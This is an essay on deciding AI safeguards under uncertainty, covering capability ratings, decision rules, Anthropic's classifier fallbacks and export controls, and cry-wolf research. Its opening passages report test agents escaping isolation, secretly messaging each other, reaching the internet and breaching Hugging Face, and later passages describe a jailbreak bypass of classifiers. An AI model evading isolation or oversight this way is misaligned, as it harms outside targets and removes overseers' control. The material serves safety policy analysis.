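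OpenAI runs these tests to learn what safeguards a model needs before release, so it gave the agents fewer safeguards than its public models have. This was safe only if the isolation held. The company also intended most agents to work separately, but they had found a way to leave each other messages. By sharing discoveries, they could do far more than any one agent alone, and a score for a single isolated agent would not have measured that.

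There had been warning signs. An agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity that month. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared service. The security team closed the gaps it knew about and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the messages. By 8 July agents were communicating and reaching the internet again, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended access. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had never monitored the model that escaped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

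The damage was far below California's legal threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI also stopped the tests and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. If agents had already copied those weights to outside computers, the quarantine would have come too late.

OpenAI's capability rating was less clearly wrong. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below its top cyber threshold, Critical, explaining in its release report that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened (well-defended) targets without human help. After the incident, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have crossed into Critical. The agents had, after all, completed a real attack that no human directed. But an unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion, and Sol played a smaller part. People can also disagree about whether Hugging Face was a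 hardened target, and whether a group of cooperating agents counts as one model. Sol's rating may well have been correct, but the assumption that OpenAI could test its models safely with fewer safeguards was wrong.

OpenAI did not raise Sol's rating afterwards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, still described Sol as High and announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra, a newer model that was not involved in the intrusion. It is hard to find public examples of a developer raising the rating of a model it had already cleared. Anthropic's November prospectus comes close, but its finding was about future models. The lack of examples could mean that developers usually get these findings right, or that they seldom retest an old model when a stronger one is about to replace it.

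### How quickly reassurance expires

A correct finding about one model may be a poor guide to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weakness for models to find, and its security was stronger. Sol failed in every attempt, which supports its rating, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

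*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models are at the Critical level. However, it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could do with them. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error made the attack easier.

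An outside assessment of the same model, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had been more reassuring. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Still, a developer with only Irregular's result would have had a good argument for a rating below Critical.

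Time limits may matter as much as targets. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. In a separate study, AISI found that letting agents use more computation changes how capable they appear to be. Better tools can do the same. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. With new tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the least a model can do, but not the most.

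A developer whose models are below a threshold could try to predict when they will reach it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* shows how hard this is. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then two new models exceeded that trend too. If a developer's best model could handle tasks a quarter as long as those at the threshold, the developer would have 16 months before reaching it by the first estimate and about 9 by the second.

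### Deciding without a probability

OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but it did not give a probability. Suppose a developer in this position can release the model as is, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. The costs below, in millions of dollars, are invented.

| Choice | Cost if capable | Cost if not capable |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 100 | 0 |
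| Release with safeguards | 40 | 10 |
| Withhold | 35 | 35 |

To minimise expected loss, the developer needs only a rough estimate of the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Releasing without safeguards is best below 14%, releasing with safeguards is best between 14% and 83%, and withholding is best above 83%. Even if the estimates that the developer takes seriously range from 20% to 70%, it should release with safeguards, because that option is best across the whole range.

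Under maximin, the developer ignores probabilities and picks the option with the least bad worst case. The worst cases are 100, 40 and 35, so it withholds the model. It gives up a chance to lose 25 less to avoid a chance of losing 5 more, and it would do the same even if the chance of the capability were one in a million. Maximin is hard to defend if the developer knows anything about the probability.

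Minimax regret compares each option's cost with the lowest cost possible in the same situation. If the model is capable, the lowest cost is 35, so the three options have regrets of 65, 5 and 0. If it is not, the lowest cost is 0 and the regrets are 0, 10 and 35. The largest regrets for the three options are therefore 65, 10 and 35. The smallest of these is 10, so the developer releases the model with safeguards.

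Under this rule, adding an option that the developer would never choose can change which of the other options it should choose. Suppose it could also pay to protect every likely target, at a net cost of 200 if the model was harmless and 0 if it was capable. The lowest cost for a capable model is now 0, so the largest regrets of the original three options become 100, 40 and 35. The developer should now withhold the model, even though the original options have not changed.

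The precautionary principle, in its common form, is that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse failing to prevent serious harm. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner (2006) defends a more exact version, which recommends maximin only under conditions adapted from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the outcome maximin guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. In the example, the developer probably cares about saving 25, and if a cost of 35 is acceptable, a cost of 40 is hardly unacceptable, so the principle doesn't require it to withhold the model. All the conditions could hold if the model might cause mass deaths even with safeguards, and withholding it meant only a few weeks of inconvenience.

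Sunstein (2005) objects in *Laws of Fear* that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. In the example, withholding a model with hacking abilities also keeps it from defenders. CSIS notes that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A strong precautionary principle would therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability is unknown, as long as people also consider the downsides of the precautions. Here, that would favour releasing the model with safeguards over withholding it, unless the remaining danger was catastrophic.

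In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel (2014) tries to avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes by requiring precautions to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the less burdensome of two consistent precautions. Withholding the model is inconsistent if it would leave defenders exposed to comparable harm. If it wouldn't, the developer should still prefer safeguards to withholding, provided they reduce the danger enough.

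Of these approaches, expected cost with a range of probabilities seems the most useful for capability thresholds, because developers can usually learn something about the probability from tests. Gardiner's conditions help to identify the exceptions. Maximin makes sense when the developer can only guess at even the range and would give up little by being careful. A short delay before publishing weights might be such a case.

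### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

If the developer multiplies probability by damage, somebody can always justify a restriction by imagining a larger disaster. Bostrom (2009) gives the classic version of this argument in *Pascal's Mugging*, where an unarmed mugger persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the loss.

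The worked example is vulnerable to this. With its three kinds of incident, *p** is about 8.5%. If somebody claims the rarest kind would cost $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, *p** drops to 0.1%, although no test result has changed. But leaving out the rarest kind raises *p** to about 55%, which would let the developer clear models that are more likely than not to have the capability.

One response, from Gardiner, is to count only realistic threats. That excludes pure fantasy, but people who can't agree on a probability may not agree on what is realistic either. This test works better if whoever proposes a threat has to describe the steps that lead to the harm and give evidence for each. For Astra, there is strong evidence for the hacking step but no strong evidence that such an attack could do $100 trillion of damage.

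A restriction could also cause enormous losses, for example by delaying a cure for the next pandemic or a defence against somebody else's weapon. So a large imagined loss doesn't always favour restriction. But the possible losses on each side don't cancel out if there is much better evidence for one than for the other.

A developer could also ignore any probability below some cutoff, as people do when they cross a road, but small risks add up. If each of 1,000 releases carried an independent one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, every developer could dismiss its own risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%. A cutoff would have to apply to the whole series of releases, which no single company controls.

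The objection is weaker against capability thresholds than against speculation about AI in general, because the probability that a model has the capability is often far from tiny. It applies mainly to *D*, and a developer can partly answer it by calculating *p** with and without the most extreme outcomes. If the decision changes, everyone can see that it depends on those outcomes.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

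Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster needs either similar past events to count or a well-tested theory to calculate from, and that human extinction caused by AI has neither. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and giving a number makes that judgement look more exact than it is. A good record on ordinary questions helps little, because nobody can check a forecaster's accuracy on very rare events. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave 0.38%. The expected loss in the formula would be about eight times as large with the experts' estimate as with the superforecasters'.

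They recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, but they oppose using these forecasts to justify restricting AI development.

The objection succeeds against anyone who offers a precise *p** for extinction. It is weaker against estimates of the probability that a model has a particular capability, because developers can test for that. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened network did not depend on a theory of extinction. But *m* and *D* are closer to the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, and those two factors changed the result most in the worked example.

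A developer that releases a model without safeguards acts as if the expected loss were too small to justify them, even if it refuses to estimate that loss. Unreliable estimates can also be too low. AISI underestimated cyber progress in its forecasts twice within a few months, and it also overestimated how long its hardest network would last.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for measures such as fixing software flaws faster, which are worth having whether or not any model is dangerous. It is less helpful for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because the developer has to choose before anyone has a reliable estimate of the risk. Withholding the weights has real downsides if the risk is negligible, but a developer that publishes them can't take them back if the risk turns out to be significant.

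## The cost of needless restrictions

Safeguards that a model doesn't need make it slightly less useful for most users and much less useful for a few. They also hurt some people who never use the model, such as a patient whose treatment comes a year late because researchers had to work with weaker tools.

### Who pays

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, the user saw a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Somebody whose question about a blood test was flagged still got an answer, and for most everyday questions the older model's answer is probably only slightly worse.

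Biomedical researchers have more to lose. Anthropic reported at the launch that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong drug candidates. Researchers limited to Opus 4.8 had to do without that help, and their patients eventually missed out on its benefits too.

Needless restrictions slow down cyber defenders, who are trying to act before attackers do. In SecurityBrief, one practitioner reported that ordinary defensive work, such as analysing the impact of a known software flaw, often triggered the fallback. If this delays a defender in finding a flaw, everyone who runs the software is exposed for longer.

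Restrictions also burden the developer. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also lost some goodwill among customers. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

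A small group can bear most of the cost. Suppose a model lacks the dangerous capability, but its safeguards disrupt 4% of 10 million sessions a week, and each disrupted session costs an ordinary user $1. Ordinary users lose $400,000 a week. If the safeguards also delay 1,000 researchers who each lose $5,000 worth of work a week, the researchers lose $5 million a week, even if they account for a tiny share of the sessions.

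### Fable 5's restrictions and their revision

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards several times in its first three months. The company's figures for these changes measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with nearly all biology requests sent to Opus 4.8 | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged |
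| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with revised cybersecurity safeguards | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity |

The 5% figure counts every fallback, including those that stopped requests Anthropic was right to stop. The Hacker News (2026) therefore treats it as a ceiling on the rate of needless blocks, though people have misread it as the rate itself. The figure is also an average over all sessions. If fallbacks occurred in 4% of sessions, and all of those sessions belonged to the 5% of users who work in security or biology, those users would have had a fallback in 80% of their sessions (assuming that everyone used the model equally often). The practitioner's complaint and Anthropic's figure can therefore both be right.

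Judging by the August figure, most of the biology fallbacks at launch were probably needless. If the narrower classifier catches the same harmful requests as the old one, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks did nothing for safety. The change mainly helped students, doctors with clinical questions, and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers in these fields, who had the most to lose from the restrictions, benefited least from the change unless they joined a programme for vetted users.

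ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the September figure as a 60% cut in false positives, whereas Axios describes it as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. These measures differ because an intervention can be justified. Some of the improvement came from a change in what Anthropic wanted to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

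### The safety margin

Many of the needless blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company wants its classifiers to stop harmful or ambiguous requests, and also sets them to stop some that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The break-even rule can justify a margin like this. If answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 of every 1,000 requests at that boundary are harmless. A developer that considers harmful answers so much worse than needless blocks should therefore expect most of its blocks to be needless, and a screenshot of one silly block is weak evidence that the margin is too wide.

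The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only the requests in the margin, which were unlikely to do harm. But a wide margin leads to more reports of successful jailbreaks that expose nothing dangerous.

To judge whether the margin is the right width, outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides some evidence for cybersecurity. It reports that the classifiers scored at the top of the scale on a test measuring the share of harmful examples they flag. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, a security testing company, got useful answers to 2 of 100 dual-use queries (ones with both harmful and legitimate uses) and to none of 100 harmful ones. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

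Anthropic's August announcement gives no matching figure for biology. The company said it had verified that the narrower classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not say how many it missed. Its announcements about Fable 5 also don't estimate how many harmful requests get through in real use. That rate would be hard to measure because missed requests trigger no alert.

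Without that figure, we can't tell whether an 85% cut in fallbacks is a pure improvement or also lets through more harmful answers. Suppose 10,000 biology requests include 10 harmful ones, and the old classifier blocks 9,000 requests, including all 10. The new one blocks 1,350. If it still catches all 10, users get 7,650 more answers, all harmless. If it misses one, they get 7,649 more harmless answers and one harmful one, which is an improvement only if the harmful answer does less than 7,649 times as much damage as a needless block.

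### A wrong block and a wrong finding

A false alarm is a mistake about how dangerous a model is, which is different from mistakenly blocking a harmless request. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. If that finding is correct, the safeguards were warranted, even though they blocked a great many harmless questions. If it is wrong, every block was needless, including those on people who wanted a weapon, because the model couldn't have helped them much.

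Complaints about silly blocks are therefore weak evidence about whether the model has reached a threshold. But they matter to the decision about safeguards, because needless blocks add to the cost of safeguards. If safeguards would prevent $100 million of damage and better classifiers cut their cost from $10 million to $1.5 million without losing any protection, *p** falls from 10% to 1.5%. A developer should therefore require less evidence that a model is dangerous before applying precise safeguards than before applying crude ones.

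### Compared with what?

Anthropic defended its broad launch safeguards by comparing them with not releasing Fable at all. Waiting for much better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By that comparison, biologists lost nothing, because they had Opus 4.8 both before and after the launch, and everyone else got a better model sooner. Compared with an unrestricted release, however, biologists lost the best model available for the work they cared about most.

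The right baseline for measuring a restriction's cost depends on whether the model has the capability. If it doesn't, the baseline is a release without the extra safeguards. A developer that used "no release" as its baseline would count even a very clumsy restriction as a gain and would have no reason to look for the mistake. If the model does have the capability, the baseline is a release with the narrowest adequate safeguards the developer could have had ready in time. Critics who use an unrestricted release as the baseline overstate the loss, because that release was never a serious option.

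Suppose a model is worth 100 units a week to users without restrictions, 90 with crude safeguards and 98 with precise ones. Both kinds of safeguard give the same protection, but the precise ones take eight weeks to build. If the model is capable, releasing it immediately with crude safeguards gives users 720 units of value over those eight weeks, while waiting gives them nothing. So Anthropic's defence is strong for the first weeks after a launch. It gets weaker once precise safeguards are possible, because users then lose 8 units of value for each week the crude ones stay in place, with no gain in protection.

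### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order to set up a voluntary system for vetting such models before release.

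The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and had told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, in a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies', were a concern. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason not to exaggerate.

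Officials believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and told Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the models. One of them told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The government also worried about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of trusted users that officials had already approved, and the government suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons.

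In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem and declined to do anything, but a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws. It later confirmed that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if the government recalled every model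 with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost no new models.

Many security researchers agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that had more than 40 signatures within two days, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report, said that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask. In Scientific American, Peter Swire added that the United States harms its own security if its allies can't protect their critical infrastructure. Senator Mark Warner questioned the administration's motive, telling CyberScoop that it had been open about its hostility toward Anthropic.

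On 26 June the government let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back.

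### Was it a false alarm?

The dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards had failed badly enough to give the public the underlying model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Nobody disputed that the model had this ability, so this wasn't a false alarm about a capability threshold. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at this than all but the most skilled human experts.

Amazon's demonstration is weak evidence that the bypass unlocked Fable's most dangerous abilities. If even Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, the result would have looked much the same had the bypass unlocked only harmless requests blocked as a safety margin. A better test would have used tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. The government would have been right about the danger if the bypass had worked on those tasks, and the alarm would have been false if it had repeatedly failed.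 Anthropic keeps 30 days of Fable's traffic, so investigators could also have checked whether anyone else had used the technique and what they got from it.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from finding that weaker models could do the same. But Moussouris reached a similar view from the report itself, and Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. However, in a brief test before the launch, the UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks. It was therefore reasonable to worry about a serious failure, even if Amazon hadn't found one.

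The lifting of the controls is weak evidence about whether they were needed. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, so officials could have lifted the controls because the danger had passed or because it had never existed. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the decision followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns, which is compatible with either explanation.

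On the public evidence, the alarm about the bypass was probably false. The worry about Chinese access is harder for outsiders to judge, since it may rest on intelligence they haven't seen. But that worry was about Mythos's list of trusted users, and a source close to Anthropic said it had already cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. Removing other suspect organizations from the list would have done far less harm than taking Fable away from everyone.

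Officials who had only a day to decide could still have been right to act, but an 18-day suspension is harder to defend than a short one. If losses build up steadily, a three-day suspension would have caused a sixth as much loss, and the government could have extended it if harder tests had confirmed the danger. Suppose the 18-day suspension was justified only if the chance of a serious failure was above 12%. A three-day suspension that gave the same protection would have been justified at any chance above about 2%.

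The alarm still caused some disruption for Fable's users after the order ended and the model came back, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### False alarms in health and environmental regulation

AI has too few cases to estimate how often restrictions turn out to be needless, but other fields have longer records. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked at 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation or a needless scare. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and papers, many by critics of precautionary regulation.

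A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. International scientific reviews took priority as evidence over national ones, and individual studies counted only if there were no reviews.

Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list them as the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the rest were scares that never led to regulation, cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks, and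 cases where reducing one risk would have increased another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but questioned the study's criteria. In Cox's view, the study classed many very uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Criteria like these can make even a nonexistent risk count as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

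The false-alarm rate also depends on how one counts the undecided cases. Four false alarms in 88 cases is about 5%, but four in the roughly 33 cases that the study classed as either real risks or false alarms is about 12%. If half of the undecided cases later proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise to nearly 20. Some undecided cases may never be resolved, because a ban can prevent the exposure that would have shown whether the substance was safe.

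These percentages do not measure the share of all regulations that are needless, because the sample contains only cases that somebody had complained about. It would miss needless rules that attracted no attention and most rules that worked well. The study also leaves out harm from scares that regulators did not act on, such as the fall in British vaccination rates after a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

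The June export controls meet the study's first condition, since the government acted, but it is less clear whether they meet the second. The evidence that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous is fairly strong, but that condition also requires general agreement among scientists and regulators, and the government has not conceded the point. Hansen and colleagues would probably have classed the case as undecided.

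A false alarm can also follow from a good decision. In 1976 twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill, and tests found a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The US government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth spending $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. If it could have prevented only half the loss, the chance needed to be above about 7%.

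That calculation leaves out the harm from the vaccinations, which included some deaths. It also leaves out a cheaper option suggested by one of the government's advisers, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

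## Lost credibility and the cry-wolf effect

A false alarm can keep doing harm after the needless restriction it led to has ended, if people become less willing to act on the next warning. This drop in response is called the cry-wolf effect. It makes false alarms more harmful, so it raises the break-even probability by an amount that depends on how strongly people react.

### What counts as crying wolf

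The term "cry-wolf effect" comes from Aesop's fable. In the version LeClerc (2014) quotes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a shepherd boy keeps calling for help against a wolf that isn't there. When a real wolf comes, the farmers ignore him and it eats the whole flock. The moral is about liars, but psychologists also use the term for honest mistakes, so a company accused of crying wolf may have made something up or may simply have been wrong.

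A warning can be correct even if the harm it warned of never occurs. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood, nine out of ten such warnings should pass without one. Similarly, if a developer adds safeguards whenever there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous, seven out of ten of those models should turn out not to be.

A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Few important systems failed on 1 January, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem. People may conclude the same about a model that is good at hacking if a company holds it back while defenders fix the flaws it has found.

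The public doesn't agree on what a false alarm is. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people in areas with recent tornado warnings or tornadoes to define the term. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and a few people in that group talked about being lied to.

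### Electric shocks and tornadoes

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory by threatening people with electric shocks. In an early experiment, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they couldn't avoid, and measured their fear by heart rate. In the false-alarm experiments, published in 1984, Breznitz announced a shock, cancelled it, and then announced another. People reacted less strongly to the second threat. But less fear doesn't necessarily mean less action, since people can take shelter without being afraid.

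Tornado casualties provide evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where this share was higher, with other factors held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

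Longer notice of tornadoes saved about as many people as false alarms harmed. Simmons and Sutter therefore doubted that forecasters could reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Forecasters have since moved towards fewer false alarms anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they now use a higher threshold for warning, and so miss more tornadoes.

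Trainor and colleagues asked people directly whether they had acted on warnings, which casualty figures can't show. They conducted 804 telephone interviews, each within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings. Each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds that a person had done anything to protect themselves. If half of the people in one county acted on a warning, about 45% would be expected to act in a similar county with a ratio ten percentage points higher.

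About 65% of the people interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Their ratings also didn't predict what they did. If false alarms work by making people lose faith in warnings, people should have to notice them first, so perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that the study didn't measure. Only 11% of the households contacted took part, which is another reason for caution.

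*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a different result, based on four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Asked how they would react after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of it. Many were relieved that no tornado had come.

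This doesn't show that false alarms make people more careful, because somebody who follows the weather closely may notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often. In the average respondent's county, about 87% of warnings were false, so the surveys provide less evidence about places where warnings are usually right.

Evidence on hurricanes is more reassuring. LeClerc cites research finding that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond in future.

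### Experiments with many alarms

Experiments can vary the false-alarm rate while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer program advised most of the players, using a different cutoff for each group. LeClerc's fuller account gives the results for the 354 students analyzed.

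| Chance of a freeze at which the program advised salting | Share of salting advice that was a false alarm | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means players agreed with the program no more often than people who never saw its advice. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but at the highest cutoff the advice stopped influencing decisions, perhaps because the program had missed most of the freezes. Moving the cutoff from 20% to 30% tripled the misses but had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

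Telling players the chance of a freeze worked better. With the 20% cutoff, it reduced the average expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. Players also followed the advice more often.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports a similar result from a game with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, a player either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Some players saw the probability of the loss, some saw only a recommendation, and others saw both or neither. Seeing the probability made the most difference when the forecast called for something other than the player's usual choice. In those rounds, players with only a recommendation made the better choice 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 88% to 94% for players who saw the probability.

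After a false alarm, players in every group that received forecasts were less likely to follow the next warning, and they fell back on what they would have done without a forecast. The drop was more than 50% larger for players who saw only recommendations. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained how they had calculated the recommendations, but this was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

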